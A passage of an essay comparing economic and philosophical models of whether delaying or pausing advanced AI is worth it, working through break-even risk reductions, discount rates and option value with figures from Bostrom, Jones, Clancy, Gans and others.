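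The point about prediction is a good objection to detailed forecasts of the far future, but it is weaker against the simple claim that if AI kills everyone, there will be no more human generations. People can prefer to have descendants without knowing how those descendants would live.

The comparison with an asteroid raises a different difficulty, because a civilisation of machines could console us only if we believed the machines had experiences worth having. Even someone who believed that might care more about human beings, just as most parents would not feel compensated if a stranger's child replaced their own.

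Supporters of this argument usually think that the risk from AI is low and that a pause would do little to reduce it, because aircraft and cars became safer mainly through use. If both claims are true, a long delay would be hard to justify even on an impersonal view. But counting only living people does not necessarily favour speed if the claims are wrong. In Bostrom's tables, people who care only about their own lives should often wait for years.

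### What living people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for counting only people alive today. He finds this strange because Bostrom had argued earlier, in "Astronomical Waste" and elsewhere, that humanity's survival matters more than the speed of progress. Bostrom says that he leaves the impersonal view for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström considers this an excuse. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, because politicians may take the calculations as advice.

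That is a fair worry about how others will use the paper, but it doesn't show that any of the calculations are wrong. His objection about preferences is more fundamental, because Bostrom mostly counts how long and how well people live, whereas people also want other things, including for humanity to continue after them. Häggström expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, would reject the question. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible.

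Readers raised similar objections when the paper came out, and Bostrom answered some of them. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it might be one part of a more complicated view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". He agreed that wanting one's children to have happy lives favours a later launch, but replied that people also want this for their parents, which favours an earlier one. He also agreed that some people don't want the world to end, and said that this preference belongs in an analysis of extinction risk.

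Among people already alive, concern for parents and concern for children may well balance out. But nothing offsets concern for people not yet born, because they can't die during the wait. All they need from the present generation is that humanity survives.

Even a little concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, people who want the longest expected life should launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%. Bostrom's formula implies that if they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected life-years for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

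Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't require everybody to agree, because that would amount to a ban. One of Bostrom's readers made the related point that in surgery, which Bostrom uses as a comparison, the patient decides rather than a planner. Bostrom replied that working out the risks of an operation can help the patient choose, and that the same analysis is useful for AI whoever ought to make the decision.

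This seems right, but surgery endangers only the patient, who accepts the risk in return for the benefit, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather wait. A majority vote would not remove that conflict, because most people are young or healthy enough to survive a delay of a few years and would be deciding for the minority who are not.

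## How much must a year of delay reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worth it?

People weigh the same two losses whether or not they can wait for AI's benefits. A catastrophe that kills everyone, or permanently ends human control of the future, destroys the whole benefit stream, which is worth V. A delay loses only part of V, so an analyst can write both losses as shares of V and compare them.

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that exactly offsets the loss from a delay. If a year's delay loses 3% of V, it must lower the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points to break even, for example from 10% to 7%.

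### One point, three points or eleven

Suppose AI's benefits start at one unit a year and grow by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 3%. Their present value, V, is then 100 units, so the losses from a year's delay given earlier in units are also percentages of V.

Arithmetic: break-even risk reductions for a one-year delay

| Effect of the delay | Units lost, out of 100 | Break-even fall in risk |
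|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | 1.0 | 1 point |
| Postponement | 3.0 | 3 points |
| Loss of the first year, then of a tenth of every later year | 10.9 | 11 points |

Two people could agree that a year of safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and still disagree about whether the pause is worth it, because one expects AI progress to catch up afterward and the other expects the benefits to stay a year behind.

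At a discount rate of 7%, the three figures rise to 5, 7 and 14 points. A higher rate also gives less weight to the losses from a catastrophe, most of which lie far in the future, so a delay must reduce the risk by more to be worth it.

Longer delays change how the three cases rank. A ten-year delay breaks even if it reduces risk by about 10 points under catch-up, 26 under postponement and 19 with the permanent shortfall, assuming that the shortfall is still a tenth. Critics of a pause sometimes concede that five years would be worth it for a ten-point fall in risk. That fall would be more than enough under catch-up, where five years lose only 5% of V, but too small under postponement, where they lose 14%.

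The exact break-even also depends on the starting risk, p. If a delay loses a share c of V, people can expect (1 − p)V without it and (1 − p′)(1 − c)V with it, where p′ is the lower risk. Setting the two equal gives:

Break-even fall in risk = (1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

A higher starting risk lowers the break-even reduction, because people are less likely to live to enjoy the delayed benefits. If the starting risk is 50%, the three figures fall to 0.5, 1.5 and 6.1 points.

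By this calculation, a delay is never worth it if the starting risk is smaller than c, because even eliminating the risk would gain less than the delay loses. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should therefore reject a year's delay.

### When today's world is also at stake

That verdict is too harsh on delay, because V includes only the extra welfare that AI brings. A catastrophe that kills everyone also ends the lives people would have had without AI, while a delay leaves those lives as they are. If X is the present value of that ordinary welfare, catastrophe loses V + X and the break-even falls to roughly:

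Break-even fall in risk ≈ cV/(V + X)

Arithmetic: break-even fall in risk for a one-year delay, in percentage points

| Value of the existing world | Catch-up | Postponement | With a permanent 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Equal to V | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Four times V | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Ten times V | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The third row would apply if AI made life a quarter better forever. So the less AI would improve the world, the less a year of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worth it.

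If launching AI would cause the catastrophe, waiting also gives everyone one more ordinary year before facing that risk. Suppose the existing world is worth V, also grows by 2% a year, and faces a 20% risk. The break-even reduction in risk under postponement then falls from 1.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

Someone who distrusts estimates of the value of endless streams of benefits can start from what people pay to avoid dying. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, does this in an interview with Gilson (2026). American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person, about $86,000.

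Jones and Summers estimated that a year without any research would cost 0.56 of a year's income, or about $48,000 per person. On that estimate, halting all research for a year would be worth it if it cut everyone's chance of dying by half a percentage point. If ideas get harder to find and the income gap left by the pause slowly closes, 0.2 points would be enough. These figures ignore future generations, but they also assume growth at today's pace, and faster growth from AI would raise them.

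Jones himself uses the $10 million figure to calculate how much to spend on safety, which need not involve delay. Gilson reports that Jones finds it worthwhile to spend at least 1% of American output on safety, and slightly over 8% on average across 10 million simulations. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero because the risk is negligible or the spending achieves nothing. A pause should therefore also be compared with safety spending, which might reduce some of the risk without making patients wait.

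### Ten million years for one percentage point

If welfare is never discounted, the break-even almost vanishes. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own:

1. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
2. With advanced technology, the resources of each star could power about 10^42 computing operations a second.
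3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations a second.

Dividing the total by what one brain needs gives room for 10^38 simulated lives a century, so each second of delay forgoes about 10^29 lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also considers 10 billion biological humans around each star. Delay would still forgo more than 10^13 lives a second.

Despite these numbers, he concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny share of the possible benefits, while extinction loses all of them. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

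This exchange rate implies that a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value. Astronomy gives a similar figure. The expansion of the universe puts about 160 billion stars permanently out of reach every year, according to Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*. That is about one in six billion of the roughly 10^21 stars still in reach.

In the delay models, this is postponement with a fixed end date, because people start using the stars later but the stars still burn out at the same time. Ord also finds that delay is a loss in this case.

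Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting, though the exchange rate itself hardly can.

Arithmetic: the postponement that a one-point fall in risk pays for, when the risk is small and only V counts

| Discount rate | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4 months |
| 1% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 100 years |
| None, on Bostrom's figures | Over 10 million years |

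Few people would wait 10 million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point, if only because nobody can predict a policy's effects that far ahead. But even at a discount rate of 0.1%, a one-point reduction would justify ten years of delay, far more than most advocates of pacing ask for.

The same paper allows that people who take a person-affecting view have more reason to hurry.

### What waits in the economists' models

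Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that short delays in adopting a fast-growing technology are "not very consequential" for discounted welfare. How much that should reassure supporters of a pause depends on whether the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it.

In their model, the quality of the new technology rises at a fixed rate from the start, whether or not anyone uses it. A business that adopts it a year late therefore gets the version it would have had anyway, which is catch-up. A year's delay loses only the first year's output. With their discount rate of 4%, that is 1.4% of the present value of the technology's output if quality grows by 2.6% a year, and 0.2% if it grows by 3.8%. Under postponement, the loss would be 3.9% in both cases. Their remark therefore supports holding back finished models more than it supports a pause in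 training, which would stop much of the improvement.

They also ask how quickly businesses should adopt such a technology if it might be harmful. In their example, people initially think there is a 20% chance of a disaster, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology when it strikes can't give it up. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage. Their disaster harms industries but doesn't end humanity, so these figures don't show how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to be worth it.

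Jones (2024) does study extinction. An online post that summarises and extends his paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, explains his simplest version, in which people can run AI for some years and then shut it down. AI raises consumption by a rate g each year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. People should keep running it until:

Value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g ÷ yearly risk

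Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. This ratio rises as they get richer, because each extra purchase benefits them less, but they would still lose everything if they died.

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should stop when the ratio reaches 10. His rule implies that they should run AI for 40 years if the curvature of utility is 1, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the curvature is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch AI on, because growth divided by risk is only 5.

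Another model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), gives much the same pattern for a risk that builds up as the economy grows. When curvature is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When it is 1 or below, society should tolerate much more risk, and more still if growth is faster.

Jones's 33% is the risk people would accept to have AI at all, so it shouldn't be used as the risk they should accept to avoid a delay. In his simple version, growth ends for good once people shut AI down, and in a richer version they either use AI forever or never use it. Both versions compare AI with permanently forgoing its benefits, which is a much larger loss than postponing them. Someone who would accept a 33% risk to have AI at all should still wait a year to lower it to 30%, because at that starting risk a year's delay is worth it if it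 lowers the risk by at least 2 points.

*‘The AI Dilemma’* adds a six-month pause to the model. AI would bring 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%. The pause postpones this boom and lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, while the economy keeps growing by 2%. It raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause adds 3.27% to the discounted value of the future.

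The post also estimates the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls while people wait. Its answers range from no pause at all to 13 years, by which time the risk has fallen from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025, the author reported an error in the code behind these results. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in more cases than the original table shows.

### Pausing science for a year

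Matt Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate left out the harm that progress might do, but he deals with that harm in an earlier report, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023). There he imagines that all science stops for a year. After a long lag, income in every later year is 0.25% lower than it would have been, and death rates stay permanently behind their old path. His model is thus a growth freeze with a permanent proportional loss.

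In return, pausing science for a year delays the start of what he calls the "time of perils" by a year. This period begins when small groups become able to engineer deadly viruses, which he expects to happen at some point, perhaps around 2038.

A short version of his calculation covers a child born on the day the danger begins, and a grandchild. An extra year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.39% better through higher income and better health, but it exposes both of them to one more year of danger. The two effects cancel if the danger kills 0.2% of people a year. In his preferred full model, the break-even rate is 0.12%.

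He takes his forecasts from a tournament in which biosecurity experts debated with superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting short-term events. The superforecasters' answers imply that the new danger would kill about 0.002% of people a year, and the experts' imply about 0.04%. Both are well below the break-even, so pausing science would do more harm than good if the only danger were pandemics that humanity survives.

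Accounting for extinction changes the result. The two groups' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of more than 140. Clancy calculates how valuable the future beyond the present era must be for a pause to be worthwhile, measuring that value in years of the whole world's present welfare.

| Forecast | Extra yearly risk of extinction | Value of the future at which a pause pays, in years of present welfare |
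|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000–91,000 |
| Biosecurity experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95–472 |

The ranges come from two ways of modelling health, and the more realistic one gives the lower figures. If people keep living much as they do now and income grows by 1% a year, their future is worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4%. For it to be worth 19,000 years, the rate would have to be 0.05%. Someone who trusts the experts could therefore favour a pause at a fairly ordinary discount rate, while someone who trusts the superforecasters, as he is inclined to, would need a rate close to zero.

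None of these figures is a break-even point for slowing AI. He leaves out the dangers of AI, partly because AI companies do most of their research outside universities. His pause also spares people only one year of exposure to a danger without reducing the danger itself, which is what supporters of an AI slowdown want to do.

### Waiting while other dangers continue

During a delay, the world also stays exposed to other dangers, some of which superintelligence might have prevented. Binder's simple model of 2021 turns this into a rule about timing. If a launch becomes safer every year but the world also runs a background risk every year, people have the best chance of surviving if they launch when the risk of the launch has fallen to:

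Background risk ÷ (background risk + speed of safety progress)

Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the risk that a launch ends in disaster falls by a tenth each year. People should then wait until the launch risk is about 1%. If it starts at 50%, that takes about 38 years.

The model counts only survival, so it ignores any other drawback of waiting. If the benefits are postponed and discounted at 3%, the discount rate works like an extra 3% of background risk. The threshold then rises to 23%, and people reach it after seven and a half years. That would be a long pause even at the discount rate American agencies use, but it depends entirely on safety improving by 10% a year.

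The rule also shows how sharing a safety technique could backfire. A government that fears losing a war might put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1%, so it would launch once the danger fell to about 9%. Humanity as a whole should wait until the danger fell to 1%. A new technique that lowered the danger from 15% to 8% could prompt that government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

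McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives a more general version of the same condition. Delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the other dangers that superintelligence could reduce, and to raise it if those other dangers are larger. Most advocates of a pause think AI is the largest danger, so on their own estimates delay would tend to lower total risk.

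### If the danger lies in each advance

Every break-even above assumes that waiting lowers the risk, but it may not. As Gan explains, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) separate risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress. A powerful model already in use creates the first kind, since each month is another chance for something to go wrong. Training a stronger model creates the second, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. If developers take the same steps more slowly, they face the same risk from the steps and spend longer exposed to the models they already have.

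Suppose ten advances separate today's AI from superintelligence, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, and existing systems add 0.5% a year.

Arithmetic: total chance of catastrophe

| How people get there | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Ten advances in 5 years | 20.3% |
| Ten advances in 10 years, with no better safety | 22.3% |
| Ten advances in 10 years, each half as dangerous | 14.0% |

In this case, slowing down by itself makes people slightly less safe. Their chance of survival improves only if the extra five years reduce the risk of each advance from 2% to below 1.75%.

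Even halving the danger of every advance might not justify the slowdown. That reduction lowers the total risk by 6.3 points, while five years of postponement lose 14% of V. If only AI's own benefits count, the slowdown is worth it under catch-up but not under postponement.

A delay can lower the risk only if people use the time well or if time helps in another way, such as by letting governments prepare. In Gan's scenario, the policy that leaves customers without new services for 30 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but only if safety research meets his minimum level of productivity.

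Delay can also increase the risk of catastrophe. Clancy describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a richer society spends more on protecting itself, so faster growth could get people through a dangerous period sooner. A pause that made everyone poorer would then prolong the danger. The argument is stronger against a halt to all growth than against a pause in training AI, because the rest of the economy could keep growing during an AI pause and pay for protection.

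A pause may also come too late. Clancy finds that stopping science brings only losses if the knowledge needed to cause the harm has already spread. The equivalent for AI would be pausing training after dangerous models are freely available.

### Waiting to find out

Waiting may be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, because people might learn whether AI is dangerous before they make a choice they can't undo. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

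Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system would kill everyone, and both the existing world and AI's benefits are worth 100. Launching now is worth 160 on average. Now suppose a year of testing would expose half of all dangerous systems, and people would never launch a system that failed. By simple arithmetic:

1. If the system is safe, people keep the existing world and get AI's benefits a year late. An 80% chance of 197 adds 158.
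2. If it is dangerous and the test exposes it, they keep the existing world. A 10% chance of 100 adds 10.
3. If it is dangerous and the test misses it, they lose everything.

Waiting is therefore worth 168, which is 8 more than launching now. Even a test that detected 12% of dangerous systems would justify the year's delay. But if the existing world had no value, the test would help only if developers could repair a dangerous system, because cancelling AI forgoes its benefits, as a catastrophe does.

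How much people learn by waiting is harder to say. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just from the passage of time, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their example, the perceived probability that a disaster is coming falls slowly, from 20% to 19.2% after one year without a disaster and to about 8% after 20 years.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions that assumption. Some harms appear only when people use AI. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in tests but still change how millions of people behave. If people can discover such harms through use and then stop, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption can be the more cautious choice.

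Suppose the harm would be four times as large as the benefit, and that people decide twice, in two periods of equal importance. Without learning, they should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If a first period of use would settle the matter, they should adopt it at any chance up to 40%, because a bad result costs them one period while a good one lets them continue. (The draft's formula for this limit has a minus sign where its own derivation gives a plus, which would put the limit at 67%.)

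Gans finds that when people can't reverse adoption, those who expect AI to be beneficial should slow down, while those who are moderately pessimistic may still want to try a little of it. This is good advice about misinformation or cheating in schools, but it can't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to use what they had learned. People have to learn about that danger from laboratory tests and weaker models, so a pause that also halted such tests would lose much of its option value.

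People who die during the delay also lose the option. If we count only what AI would add to a person's own life and discount it at 3% a year, someone with an average 0.75% chance of dying this year loses 3.7% of that benefit by waiting a year. Someone with a 10% chance of dying loses almost 13%. For the delay to be worth it to them, it would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by up to 13 percentage points, however much everyone else learned in the meantime.
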